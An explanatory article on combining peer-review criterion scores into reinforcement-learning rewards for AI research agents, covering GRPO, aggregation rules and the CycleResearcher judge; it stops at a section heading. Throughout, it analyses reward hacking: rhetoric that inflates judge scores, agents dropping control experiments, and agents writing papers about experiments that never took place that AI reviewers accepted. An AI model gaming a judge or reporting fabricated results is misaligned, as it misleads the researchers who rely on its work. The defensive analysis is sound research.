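# Combining review criteria into a training reward for AI research agents

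## Review criteria, training rewards and the rules that connect them

An AI research agent is a language model, or a system built around one, that proposes research ideas, plans or runs experiments, or writes papers. Developers can train such an agent by reinforcement learning, in which a scorer grades the agent's outputs and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In mathematics or programming, the scorer can check an answer or run a test. A research paper has no answer key, so developers have borrowed from peer review, where a reviewer grades a paper on several qualities, such as soundness (whether the methods and evidence support the claims) and novelty. In training, the reviewer is normally a second language model, called the judge. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?*, a survey by Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), describes using a reviewer model's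 scores as the reward for a model that writes manuscripts.

A review contains scores on several criteria, but the training algorithm takes a single scalar reward. The function that combines the scores into that reward is called an aggregation rule. The choice of rule determines which weaknesses an agent can keep or acquire while its reward continues to rise.

### The ICLR review form

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is a large annual machine-learning conference. Researchers can download its reviews in bulk, which is a major reason its review form appears so often in work on judge models. A reviewer summarizes the paper, lists its strengths and weaknesses, and grades soundness, presentation and contribution, each as a whole number from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent). The reviewer then gives an overall rating.

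ICLR's 2026 reviewer guide lists four questions for reviewers to answer before recommending acceptance or rejection: what problem the paper tackles, whether the approach is well motivated and well placed in the literature, whether the paper supports its claims, and how significant the work is. The third question corresponds to soundness, since it includes whether the results are correct and scientifically rigorous. The fourth corresponds to contribution, and according to the guide, a paper can be valuable without state-of-the-art results.

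Reviewers can choose only certain numbers for the overall rating, although people usually describe it as running from 1 to 10. Yearly counts in *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026) show that reviewers used only 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10 between 2022 and 2025. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) reproduces the labels: 1 is a strong reject, 5 is marginally below the acceptance threshold, 6 is marginally above it, and 10 is a paper the conference should highlight. In 2026 the values changed to 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10.

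Reviewers combine the three criterion scores into an overall rating by their own judgment, without a formula. In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) used 75,859 reviews of ICLR 2026 submissions to estimate how reviewers do this. They fitted the most accurate function they could, assuming only that a higher criterion score never lowers the overall rating. Contribution accounted for 47% of the criteria's power to predict the rating, followed by soundness and then presentation. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) also found that contribution correlated most strongly with the rating, followed by soundness. Reviewers differ in how they combine the scores. Under a simplified model of the acceptance decision, Kitch and Shah estimate that nearly 16% of decisions would change if every reviewer combined the scores as the community does overall.

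### How a judge model fills in the form

A developer gives the judge the agent's paper and a prompt that reproduces the form. The template in *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (2025) is typical. It has a short summary, strengths and weaknesses, the three criterion scores from 1 to 4, and then an overall rating from 1 to 10. A prompt in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) instructs the model to cite evidence from the paper, reason briefly on each scoring question, and then put the number after the word "Rating", a fixed format that a script can read. Developers who train agents on ideas instead of finished papers change some of the criteria, for example by adding feasibility.

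Once the form is complete, the developer can use only the overall rating or combine the criterion scores by an explicit rule. *CycleResearcher* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a judge, CycleReviewer, that fills in the whole form for several simulated reviewers, but it uses only the average overall score as the reward.

When the reward is a judge's overall rating, it depends on the judge's implicit rule for combining criterion scores, which may differ from the human one. Kitch and Shah compared human reviews of ICLR 2024 papers with reviews of the same papers by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70b, both old models by now. GPT-4o was far more consistent than the human reviewers in how it combined criterion scores into a rating (the unexplained squared error was 0.32, against 1.25 for humans). Its mapping differed from the human one by a mean squared error of 0.97, or roughly one rating point.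 For Llama the figure was 5.16, or more than two points. Kitch and Shah acknowledge that two models are too few to generalize from, but the difference between them is a reason to measure a judge's implicit rule before training on its ratings.

### From a reward to a changed policy

The policy is the model in training, here the research agent. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which many current systems use to update the policy. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, distinguishes good results from ordinary ones by training a second large model to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO doesn't need that second model because it compares each attempt's reward with those of the policy's other attempts at the same prompt.

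For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ outputs. The DeepSeek team used 64 per question. Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, who train a model to propose research ideas, use eight per request. The judge and the aggregation rule give each output a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm computes the output's advantage:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

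A positive advantage means that the output scored above its group's average. The algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make every token (a word or piece of a word) of that output more likely in its context, and does the reverse for outputs with a negative advantage. To limit the change, a clipping term removes the incentive to push a token's probability beyond a narrow band around its old value in one update, and a penalty discourages the policy from moving far from a reference copy of itself.

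Suppose an agent writes four papers for one prompt and the judge rates them 3, 5, 6 and 6. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is about 1.22.

| Output | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −2 | −1.63 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 6 | +1 | +0.82 |
| D | 6 | +1 | +0.82 |

Training makes C and D more likely and A less likely, and B has no direct effect. (These figures divide by $G$ inside the standard deviation. Some software divides by $G-1$, which gives −1.41 and +0.71. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on this convention.)

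Subtracting two points from all four rewards leaves the advantages unchanged, because GRPO compares each paper's reward only with the others in its group. Under a weighted sum, a criterion on which the whole group scores the same therefore has no effect on the advantages. If all the papers in a group have a soundness of 1, for example, only presentation and contribution determine which of them the update reinforces. A criterion's influence thus depends on how widely its scores vary within a group as well as on its nominal weight. Gu and colleagues note that a group whose rewards are all equal does not contribute to the update.

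The advantage is also the same for every token of an output. If a paper wins because of its clear introduction, training also reinforces any faulty experiment in it. Over many samples this partly averages out, since faulty experiments also appear in papers that lose, but only to the extent that the aggregation rule penalizes them.

The division by the standard deviation is contested. In a group with rewards 5, 5, 5 and 8, the best output receives an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. A group with rewards 5, 5, 5 and 5.1 produces the same advantages, so a difference of 0.1 points, which may be only noise from the judge, moves the policy as much as a difference of 3 points. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticizes the division because it gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. It proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that only subtracts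 the mean, which would give the best outputs in these two groups advantages of 2.25 and 0.075. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the variant also gives less weight to prompts where a few attempts succeed among many failures, and those rare successes may be what the model most needs to learn from. With a noisy judge, a rare high score is harder to trust than a correct answer to a mathematics problem, so the case for dropping the division seems stronger for research agents, though neither source tests it on them.

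*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* identifies another bias, which is independent of the criteria. The original formula averages over the length of each output, so a long bad output gets a smaller penalty per token than a short bad one. In an experiment with a small model on mathematics problems, removing both biases made wrong answers considerably shorter. An agent that writes whole papers could start writing longer ones for the same reason, even if its judge doesn't favor length.

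### Aggregation rules as exchange rates

The simplest aggregation rule is a weighted sum. With $S$, $P$ and $C$ for soundness, presentation and contribution,

$$r = w_S S + w_P P + w_C C.$$

For training, it is more useful to read the weights as showing how much of one criterion makes up for a loss in another than as statements of importance, which is how people tend to read them. Suppose the weights are 0.5 for soundness, 0.3 for contribution and 0.2 for the third criterion. An agent that loses one point of soundness then recovers the lost reward by gaining one point on each of the other two. The ratio of two weights gives the rate of trade-off between their criteria, so one point of contribution makes up for 0.6 of a point of soundness, whether the paper's soundness is excellent or very poor.

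Most other rules have exchange rates too, but the rates change with the scores. In the ICLR 2026 data, for example, Kitch and Shah found that one more point on a criterion adds about 0.4 to a human reviewer's overall rating when the other two criteria stand at 1 or 2, and about 1.2 when they stand at 3 or 4. No fixed set of weights can reproduce that pattern. When Kitch and Shah restricted their fitted function to a weighted sum, it predicted held-out ratings worse than any of the more flexible versions they tried.

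In tests on artificial data, the same authors used three functions from economics, which differ in how far high scores can make up for low ones. The linear function is the weighted sum. The Cobb-Douglas function multiplies the scores, each raised to some power. If all the powers are 1, moving soundness from 1 to 2 doubles the reward, while moving it from 3 to 4 adds only a third. Low scores therefore reduce the reward sharply, but an agent can still make up for them with higher scores on other criteria. The Leontief function, in its simplest form, takes the lowest score as the reward. A paper with a soundness of 2 and higher scores on everything else gets 2, and raising the other scores further doesn't change that.

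The linear and Cobb-Douglas functions are compensatory, meaning that a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. The Leontief function is non-compensatory. Many practical rules mix the two, for instance by allowing trade-offs only above some minimum score. People seem to reason this way too. Kitch and Shah cite an interview study by Keswani and colleagues on who should get priority for a donated kidney, in which 10 of 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear adjustments that a weighted sum cannot express.

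Compensation is not a defect in itself. A conference that accepts both a careful paper with a modest result and a rougher paper with an important one is trading criteria on purpose. Refusing trades also has a drawback in training. Under the lowest-score rule, if every paper in a group has a soundness score of 2 and no lower score on any other criterion, the papers all get the same reward and the group produces no update, however much they differ in other respects. A developer has to decide which trades to allow and at what rate, knowing that the agent will make a very large number of attempts and that training will reinforce whichever trades are easiest to make.

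### Two sources of reward exploitation

Reward exploitation means raising the reward without improving the quality it is meant to measure. When the reward depends on a judge and an aggregation rule, either can be exploited.

The judge may misread a criterion. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, measured how easily this happens by having two language models rewrite 120 ICLR 2026 submissions. Each rewrite made a paper bolder or more cautious along one of six dimensions of rhetoric, and the models were told not to change the methods, reported values or findings. Five judge models graded the originals and the rewrites. Putting more emphasis on the comparisons a paper already reported raised its overall rating by 0.29 points on average, and by 0.93 with the most favourable combination of rewriter and judge. More cautious statements of novelty lowered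 it by 0.35 on average. The gap between bold and cautious versions was larger in the soundness and contribution scores than in the presentation score. If the science really stayed the same, the presentation score should have shown the larger gap, because wording belongs under presentation, but the judges treated it as evidence.

Some rewrites may have changed the scientific substance, because Li and colleagues used automatic checks to protect citations, equations, code and similar elements but relied mainly on instructions to the rewriter to preserve the scientific meaning of the prose. The effect also varied by rewriter. Applying all six bold rewrites together raised ratings by about 0.38 points when Opus 4.8 did the rewriting but by only 0.03 when GPT-5.5 did. The study found a weakness that an agent might learn to exploit, but it didn't train a model against these judges to see whether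 one would. Still, a few tenths of a point can decide which outputs GRPO reinforces when a group's scores are close together, and training searches far more widely than a handful of rewrites. A stricter prompt, which told the judges not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment, lowered the average rating by 1.36 points but left their sensitivity to rhetoric much the same.

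The rule may also reward an unwanted trade-off, even when the judge scores every criterion correctly. Suppose an agent writing to a page limit drops a control experiment to make room for a clearer exposition and a second, more ambitious application. The judge correctly lowers soundness from 3 to 2 and raises presentation and contribution from 3 to 4. Under equal weights, the average rises by a third of a point, so training moves the agent toward leaving out controls.

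Errors in judging and errors in the rule that combines the scores need different remedies. A more accurate judge does not stop an agent from giving up a control experiment for higher scores elsewhere, and if anything it rewards that trade more dependably. Nor does a stricter rule correct misreading, since a minimum soundness score has no effect if confident wording lifts the judged score above it. To tell the two problems apart, a developer can have careful human reviewers grade outputs from late in training. If their criterion scores are lower than the judge's, the judge is misreading. If they agree with every score but still would not want the paper, the rule's exchange rates between criteria are wrong. Both problems can occur in the same training run, and a rising reward curve does not distinguish them. Gu and colleagues warn that an idea generator may earn high rewards for polished descriptions,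 repackaged literature or claims of experiments that never took place. Those are mostly failures of judging, and changing the weights would not fix them.

### Four invented papers and the families of rules

We compare the rules by applying them to the same four made-up papers. We assume the judge has graded all four correctly, so any difference in how the rules treat them comes from the exchange rates alone.

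| | Soundness | Presentation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Paper 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Paper 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Paper 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Paper 1 is solid throughout and outstanding at nothing. Paper 2 is beautifully written and would matter a great deal if it were true, but its evidence does not support its claims. Paper 3 is rigorous work on a small question. Paper 4 has the same presentation and contribution scores as Paper 2, with evidence that is weak but not worthless. Each of the following kinds of rule will rank these four papers in turn:

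- Learned weights come from fitting a function to past human reviews, so that the reward combines criterion scores roughly as reviewers did.
- A predicted overall score is a single rating that the judge has learned to give from human examples, with the criterion scores left out of the reward.
- Equal weights make the reward a plain average of the criterion scores.
- Fixed penalties subtract a set amount from a main score for each criterion on which the output falls short.
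- Constrained reinforcement learning maximizes one quantity while keeping the average of another above a floor, and it does so by raising or lowering a multiplier, the price per point of shortfall, until the policy meets the floor.
- A gate is a minimum that an output must pass before its other scores count.
- A lexicographic rule compares outputs on the most important criterion first and uses the next criterion only to break ties.
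- Pareto methods keep the criteria separate and look for the Pareto front, the outputs that no other output matches on every criterion and beats on at least one.

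## Weights learned from human reviewers: the IJCAI 2017 study

A developer can estimate the weights on review criteria from past reviews instead of choosing them by hand. A hand-written rule worked badly at the 2013 AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence. The program chairs wanted reviewers to favour exciting but imperfect papers over safe ones, so they told them how to turn eight criterion scores, each from 1 to 6, into a recommendation. A paper earned a strong accept if it had a 5 or 6 on at least one criterion and a 1 on none. A clearly written paper could therefore qualify while being below average on everything else, and many reviewers ignored the instructions. Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia (2018), in *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review*, cite the episode as a reason to learn the rule from reviews.

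### One function for the whole community

The study addresses the problem that reviewers weigh criteria differently. A few reviewers who care mostly about extensive experiments may reject a highly novel paper that most of their colleagues would have accepted. The philosopher Carole Lee calls such differences commensuration bias.

Noothigattu and colleagues keep each reviewer's criterion scores but replace the overall recommendation with the output of a single function fitted to everyone's reviews. Like Kitch and Shah, they assume only that the function is monotone, so a higher criterion score never lowers the recommendation. They don't fit a separate function for each reviewer because nobody grades enough papers, and only seven reviewers in their data graded more than eight.

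Suppose reviewer $i$ gives paper $a$ the criterion scores $x_{ia}$ and the overall recommendation $y_{ia}$, and let $P(i)$ be the set of papers that reviewer $i$ graded. The fitted function minimizes what the authors call the $L(p,q)$ loss:

$$\hat f \in \underset{f\ \text{monotone}}{\arg\min}\ \left\{\sum_i \left[\sum_{a \in P(i)} |y_{ia} - f(x_{ia})|^p\right]^{q/p}\right\}^{1/q}$$

The inner sum combines the gaps between one reviewer's recommendations and the function's outputs. The outer sum combines the results across reviewers. A larger $p$ gives more influence to a reviewer's biggest gaps, and a larger $q$ gives more influence to the reviewers whom the function fits worst. With $p = q = 2$, the method is ordinary least squares. With $p = q = 1$, it adds up all the absolute gaps, regardless of which reviewer they came from.

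### Three axioms and the median

Without an answer key to show which $p$ and $q$ are right, Noothigattu and colleagues borrow a method from social choice theory, the study of how to combine votes: they write down properties that any reasonable method should have and check which exponents satisfy them. They do this for an idealized conference where every reviewer grades every paper and all reviewers agree on its criterion scores, so that they disagree only about how to combine them. The properties, or axioms, are:

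- Consensus: if all reviewers give a paper the same recommendation, the function gives it that recommendation.
- Efficiency: if one paper's recommendations, sorted from high to low, are at least as high as another's at every position, its output is at least as high.
- Strategyproofness: no reviewer can bring the outputs closer to their own opinions by misreporting those opinions.

Only $p = q = 1$ satisfies all three. In the idealized conference, the fitted value is then the median of a paper's recommendations (the lower of the two middle ones if their number is even). The median equals the common value when all reviewers agree, and it never falls when recommendations rise. A reviewer whose opinion is already above the median cannot raise the median by reporting a higher value.

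Other exponents fail in simple cases. For example, suppose two reviewers give a paper scores of 1 and 0. For any $q$ above 1, the fitted value is 0.5. If the first reviewer exaggerates and reports 2, the fitted value rises to 1, the score that reviewer wanted.

The method also fails efficiency when $p = 2$ and $q = 1$. Suppose three reviewers give paper A the recommendations 2, 0 and 0, and paper B the recommendations 0, 1 and 0. Paper A's recommendations are at least as good as paper B's when both sets are sorted, yet A gets 0.25 and B gets 0.30. The method finds the point with the smallest total distance to (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), where each pair holds one reviewer's recommendations for A and B. Each of these three points pulls on the solution with the same strength at any distance, so raising A's best recommendation mostly changes the direction of the pull, which raises B's score more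 than A's.

### What the IJCAI reviewers rewarded

The data consisted of 9,197 reviews of 2,380 papers by 1,725 reviewers for the 2017 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). Reviewers graded originality, relevance, significance, quality of writing and technical quality from 1 to 10, and gave an overall recommendation on the same scale. The function fitted with $p = q = 1$ differed from a reviewer's overall recommendations by 0.47 points on average.

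To see what each criterion contributed, Noothigattu and colleagues held three criteria at their most common scores and varied the other two. Technical quality and significance had a strong and roughly linear influence. Very bad scores for writing or relevance hurt a paper and excellent ones helped it, but differences in between had almost no effect. Noothigattu and colleagues draw no general conclusion about originality, the criterion closest to the novelty score that developers often use for research agents.

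They then recalculated every recommendation with the fitted function, ranked the papers by the median of their new recommendations, and selected the top 649, the number the conference had accepted. The two lists overlapped by 79.2%, so about 135 accepted papers were not on the new list. They regard the recalculated list as the better one, so they did not aim for full overlap. Some of the difference probably has nothing to do with reviewers' weights, because a program committee also considers things that the scores leave out.

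The choice of exponents also affects which papers are selected. Least squares selected 88.0% of the papers that $p = q = 1$ selected, and $p = q = 3$ selected 82.1% of them. A developer who runs a standard regression on old reviews is therefore choosing whose disagreement counts, probably without noticing.

### The case against the method

In *No Agreement Without Loss*, Barceló, Duarte and colleagues (2022) argue that the median discards too much information. If four reviewers give one paper 8, 8, 3 and 8 and another paper 8, 8, 9 and 8, the median gives both papers 8. They propose a stricter axiom, consistency, under which a paper that does at least as well at every position and better at one must rank strictly higher. Least squares satisfies it in the idealized conference, as does any other $p = q$ above 1. But they also prove that no continuous method satisfying both consensus and consistency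 can be strategyproof.

Barceló and colleagues object more seriously to the idealized conference, because real reviewers disagree about how sound a paper is as well as about how much soundness matters. Once they allow for this, all three original axioms fail for every finite $p$ and $q$, including $p = q = 1$. The fitted function also becomes discontinuous in the criterion scores. A tiny change to one criterion score can change which papers the function must rank above which, and a paper's result can jump by an amount that does not shrink with the change. The problem had practical consequences, since the organizers of AAAI 2022 had reportedly used the method to identify reviews with large commensuration bias.

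Part of the original result still holds if the axioms compare papers by their criterion scores as well as their recommendations. In that case, $p = q = 1$ satisfies consensus and efficiency, but not consistency or strategyproofness. Barceló and colleagues also sketch an alternative that fits a linear function to each reviewer and then combines those functions. It satisfies continuity and consistency, provided every criterion matters to at least one reviewer, but it doesn't satisfy consensus. The estimates of what influenced IJCAI reviewers describe the data and don't depend on the axioms.

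I expect strategyproofness to matter least of these properties for a training reward, because no reviewers are trying to manipulate the function if a developer fits it to an old archive and then freezes it.

The median's coarseness is a bigger concern. Suppose five reviewers graded papers with a soundness of 1 and top marks elsewhere, and recommended 6, 6, 6, 1 and 1. The mean is 4 but the median is 6, so a reward fitted with $p = q = 1$ could be as high as if all five had recommended 6.

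### What predicts ratings and decisions at ICLR

Technical quality and significance correspond roughly to soundness and contribution on the ICLR form, and that pair also ranks ahead of presentation in recent ICLR reviews. The 47% share that Kitch and Shah report for contribution is a Shapley value rather than a weight. It averages how much a criterion improves the prediction when added to each possible subset of the others. A criterion that correlates with the others can get a small share even if reviewers care about it a great deal, because the other scores already contain most of its information.

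ICLR scores do rise and fall together, at least on average. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* gives these means for 2024 and 2025:

| Outcome | Soundness | Presentation | Contribution | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted for a talk | 3.21 | 3.19 | 3.13 | 7.74 |
| Accepted as a poster | 2.87 | 2.87 | 2.67 | 6.26 |
| Rejected | 2.51 | 2.55 | 2.27 | 4.79 |
| Withdrawn | 2.34 | 2.40 | 2.08 | 4.07 |

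Averages like these can hide individual papers with lopsided scores, and the study notes that its results are correlational. It also found that in 71% of the cases where reviewers revised their scores after reading the authors' replies, they changed only the overall rating. The criterion scores in those cases don't reflect what persuaded the reviewers, so a function of those scores cannot capture it.

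The form of the function makes little difference to how well it predicts ratings of ordinary papers. On held-out ICLR 2025 reviews, Kitch and Shah's flexible function had a mean squared error of 1.257, compared with 1.280 for a weighted sum, a difference that was not statistically significant. But two functions that predict typical ratings about equally well can still give very different ratings to unusual papers.

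A developer could also fit weights to acceptance decisions. In *Decoupling Scores and Text* (2026), a simple threshold on ICLR ratings predicted the decision correctly about 91% of the time, as often as more complex models. But accuracy fell to about 50% for borderline papers with conflicting ratings, so decisions carry little information about the trade-offs that are hardest to judge.

Some features that predict acceptance would make bad rewards. *PaperScorer* (2026) predicts ICLR decisions from simple features of the text with 61.1% accuracy, and its largest weight in favour of acceptance (+0.47, on standardized features) is on paper length. Longer papers may well contain more experiments, but an agent rewarded for length could add text without running any more experiments.

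Learned weights can also vary with the prompt. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built ArmoRM, a reward model for chat assistants that scores responses on 19 objectives, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small gating network turns the prompt into non-negative weights that sum to 1, so safety can count heavily for a dangerous request and hardly at all for a mathematics problem. Most objectives correlated with verbosity, so they also subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each one to remove the correlation. But in GRPO, all the outputs in a group answer the same prompt, so the weights would be constant within the group and the rule would still be compensatory. Such weights also don't fully explain a reward model's behaviour. In *Beyond Routing Weights*, Wang, Mu and colleagues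 (2026) point out that in newer models, which route prompts to specialized experts, the routing weights show which prompts an expert receives but not how it judges the responses.

### From describing reviewers to rewarding an agent

Neither the IJCAI study nor Kitch and Shah trained an agent on a fitted function, so the arguments for and against doing so rest on reasoning rather than experiments. Even a perfect fit would only reproduce the trade-offs that reviewers make. If reviewers penalize weak evidence less when a claim is exciting, the reward function will do the same.

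The function also describes only papers that people chose to submit. Authors who can explain an important result clearly have usually checked it too, so papers that are excellent except for being unsound are rare. Reinforcement learning won't necessarily keep them rare. If sound evidence is hard to produce and the other criteria are easy to satisfy, training will push the agent toward writing such papers. Kitch and Shah's accuracy guarantee doesn't cover this, because it averages the error over the mix of criterion scores found in the reviews. A judge that predicts the overall score directly, such as CycleReviewer, can have the same gap in its training data.

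The number of score combinations without any reviews depends on the review form. IJCAI's five ten-point scales allow 100,000 combinations, and 9,197 reviews can cover at most about 9% of them. ICLR's form allows only 64 combinations, so the problem there is more likely to be combinations with a few noisy reviews than combinations with none.

Kitch and Shah prove that an uneven sample can make a linear fit misleading about which criterion matters more. Suppose, for example, that papers are either sound or unsound and either important or unimportant, and reviewers give a 1 to papers that are both sound and important and a 0 to all others. The two criteria then matter equally. The archive has 50 papers that are sound and important, 40 that are sound but unimportant, and 10 that are important but unsound. A least-squares weighted sum without a constant term gives soundness a weight of 0.17 and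 importance a weight of 0.69. Soundness gets the lower weight because 40 sound papers scored 0, compared with only 10 important ones. If an agent abandons soundness altogether, its reward falls only from 0.86 to 0.69.

The same thing can happen with the four invented papers. This example uses invented weights of 0.3 for soundness, 0.2 for presentation and 0.5 for contribution, which follow the order of influence at ICLR. It compares them with a monotone function whose fitted ratings are 6 for Paper 1's scores, 5 for Paper 3's, 8 for a paper with a soundness of 3 and top marks elsewhere, and 2 for a paper with a soundness of 1 and 2s elsewhere. The archive has no reviews with the scores of Papers 2 and 4, so Kitch and Shah's method gives each the midpoint of the range that monotonicity allows, which here runs from 2 to 8.

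| | Soundness, presentation, contribution | Weighted sum | Monotone function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper 1 | 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 6 |
| Paper 2 | 1, 4, 4 | 3.1 | 5 (midpoint) |
| Paper 3 | 4, 3, 2 | 2.8 | 5 |
| Paper 4 | 2, 4, 4 | 3.4 | 5 (midpoint) |

The weighted sum ranks the papers in the order 4, 2, 1, 3. The group's mean is 3.075, so GRPO would reinforce the two papers with poor evidence and discourage the two with good evidence. The monotone function does better because it ranks Paper 1 first, but it ties the unsound Paper 2 with the rigorous Paper 3. If reviewers would have given Paper 2 a 2, the reward is three points too high.

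Defenders of learned weights can reasonably reply that monotonicity already rules out the worst errors, because lowering soundness can never raise the reward unless another score goes up. The developer can also add deliberately bad papers to the archive and have people grade them. In the case with 50, 40 and 10 papers, adding 190 more that are important but unsound changes the weights to 0.50 for soundness and 0.10 for importance. That overcorrects, since a sound but trivial paper now gets five times the reward of an important but unsound one. Reviewers would reject both, but no weighted sum can express the requirement that a paper be both sound and important.

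Added examples help more when the function is monotone, and it matters which ones the developer picks. If reviewers grade papers like Paper 2 and give them a 2, Paper 4 keeps its reward of 5, and the agent can shift to papers like Paper 4 instead. If they grade papers like Paper 4 and give them a 3, monotonicity caps Paper 2 at 3 as well, and its midpoint drops to 2.5. The ranking becomes 1, 3, 4, 2. The most useful bad examples are the ones closest to acceptable, because each limits the reward of every paper that scores no higher on any criterion. The developer would still have to keep collecting them during training, as the agent reaches combinations of scores that nobody has graded.

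## CycleResearcher: rewarding a predicted overall score

A developer can also skip the explicit function, train a judge to predict reviewers' overall ratings, and use the prediction as the reward. Weng and colleagues built CycleResearcher this way in 2024. Its policy writes complete machine-learning papers, and CycleReviewer judges them.

### From ICLR reviews to preference pairs

The team fine-tuned Mistral-Large-2, an open model with 123 billion parameters, on the reviews of 4,189 papers submitted to ICLR 2024 to make CycleReviewer. For each new paper, CycleReviewer writes several reviews, ordered from the harshest to the most favourable, and then a senior reviewer's decision. Only the average overall rating becomes the reward.

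To test CycleReviewer, Weng and colleagues set aside one human reviewer per paper and used the average of the others' scores as the target. CycleReviewer's scores differed from the target by 0.92 points on average, and the human reviewer's by 1.16. CycleReviewer's error was therefore 21% lower, although the figure in the paper's abstract is 26.89%. Some of the advantage comes from averaging, because the mean of several simulated reviews varies less than one person's rating.

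The policy comes in three sizes, with 12, 72 and 123 billion parameters. It first learned to write papers from 12,696 accepted ones. For reinforcement learning, the prompts were the reference lists of 4,152 recent papers. The policy wrote three papers for a prompt, and the judge rated them. The paper with the highest rating became the winner, $y_w$, and the one with the lowest became the loser, $y_l$. The team then updated the policy with simple preference optimization (SimPO), a method that learns from pairs of outputs, and repeated the process with new papers from the updated policy. For a prompt $x$, the loss is

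$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives to paper $y$, $|y|$ is the paper's length in tokens, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. The constants $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ set the scale, the target margin and the strength of the last term. The first term falls as the winner becomes more probable per token relative to the loser. Because this term depends only on the difference between the two papers, training can reduce it by making both less likely, as long as the loser drops further. The last term counters this by making the winner more likely. Without it, the policy wrote repetitive, error-filled text and scored lower than a policy with no reinforcement learning.

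The formula doesn't include the judge's ratings, which only determine which paper is the winner, so a pair rated 5.3 and 5.2 carries the same label as a pair rated 7 and 3. The three papers came from one prompt at a low sampling temperature, which makes outputs more alike, and Weng and colleagues describe no minimum gap between winner and loser. Judging errors may therefore have decided many of the pairs. In *DeepReview*, a later project by an overlapping team, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested versions of CycleReviewer with 8 and 70 billion parameters on ICLR submissions. When comparing two papers, these versions gave the higher rating to the one human reviewers preferred in only about 60% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The 123-billion-parameter judge may be better, but two papers by the same model on the same references are probably harder to tell apart than two unrelated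 submissions.

### Exchange rates inside the judge

Nobody chose weights for CycleResearcher's reward, but it still has exchange rates between criteria, which CycleReviewer learned by imitating ICLR reviewers. Unlike a fitted function of criterion scores, the judge can also base the overall rating on anything else in the paper, so two papers with identical criterion scores can receive different rewards. A developer has to estimate the exchange rates from the judge's outputs, as Kitch and Shah did for GPT-4o. Weng and colleagues publish no such estimate, but their averages give a hint. The fourth column below is the unweighted mean of the three criterion scores, calculated from their figures.

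| Papers | Soundness | Presentation | Contribution | Mean of the three | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted at conferences | 2.83 | 2.91 | 2.72 | 2.82 | 5.69 |
| Preprints by people | 2.70 | 2.80 | 2.57 | 2.69 | 5.24 |
| CycleResearcher, 12 billion | 2.71 | 2.70 | 2.60 | 2.67 | 5.36 |
| CycleResearcher, 72 billion | 2.71 | 2.88 | 2.55 | 2.71 | 5.38 |
| CycleResearcher, 123 billion | 2.69 | 2.83 | 2.53 | 2.68 | 5.15 |
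| AI Scientist | 2.48 | 2.69 | 2.15 | 2.44 | 4.31 |

The preprints score slightly higher than papers from the smallest CycleResearcher model on an equal-weight average of the criteria, but lower on the judge's overall rating. The largest model also has a higher average than the smallest, but its overall rating is 0.21 lower. In both comparisons, the papers with the lower overall rating scored higher on presentation and lower on contribution. This is consistent with the judge giving contribution more weight than presentation, as human reviewers at ICLR do. But the differences are small, and the overall rating may reflect something that none of the criteria cover.

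The reward also aggregates in a second, more visible way, by averaging over simulated reviewers. Suppose one simulated reviewer notices that test data leaked into training and gives the paper a 3, while three others miss the problem and each give it a 6. The reward is 5.25, about what the judge gave the average preprint, even though one reviewer found a fatal flaw. Using the lowest rating as the reward would prevent this, but the reward would then depend on a single simulated review.

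The ranking of the four invented papers depends on the judge's hidden mapping. Two imaginary judges agree on every criterion score but give these overall ratings:

| | Soundness, presentation, contribution | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper 1 | 3, 3, 3 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| Paper 2 | 1, 4, 4 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| Paper 3 | 4, 3, 2 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Paper 4 | 2, 4, 4 | 4.5 | 7.0 |

Judge A ranks the papers 1, 3, 4, 2, and Judge B ranks them 4, 2, 1, 3. If the policy writes Papers 1, 2 and 3 for one prompt, Judge A's pair trains it to prefer the solid Paper 1 to the unsound Paper 2, while Judge B's pair trains it to prefer Paper 2 to the rigorous Paper 3. A test on ordinary submissions might not distinguish the two judges.

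Something like Judge B's behaviour does occur. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment called BadScientist, in which agents wrote papers about experiments that never took place. AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of these papers. Some reviewers raised concerns about a paper's integrity but still gave it a score high enough for acceptance. Because the criticism hardly affected the score, a policy trained only on the score would learn little from it.

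### What the reinforcement learning changed

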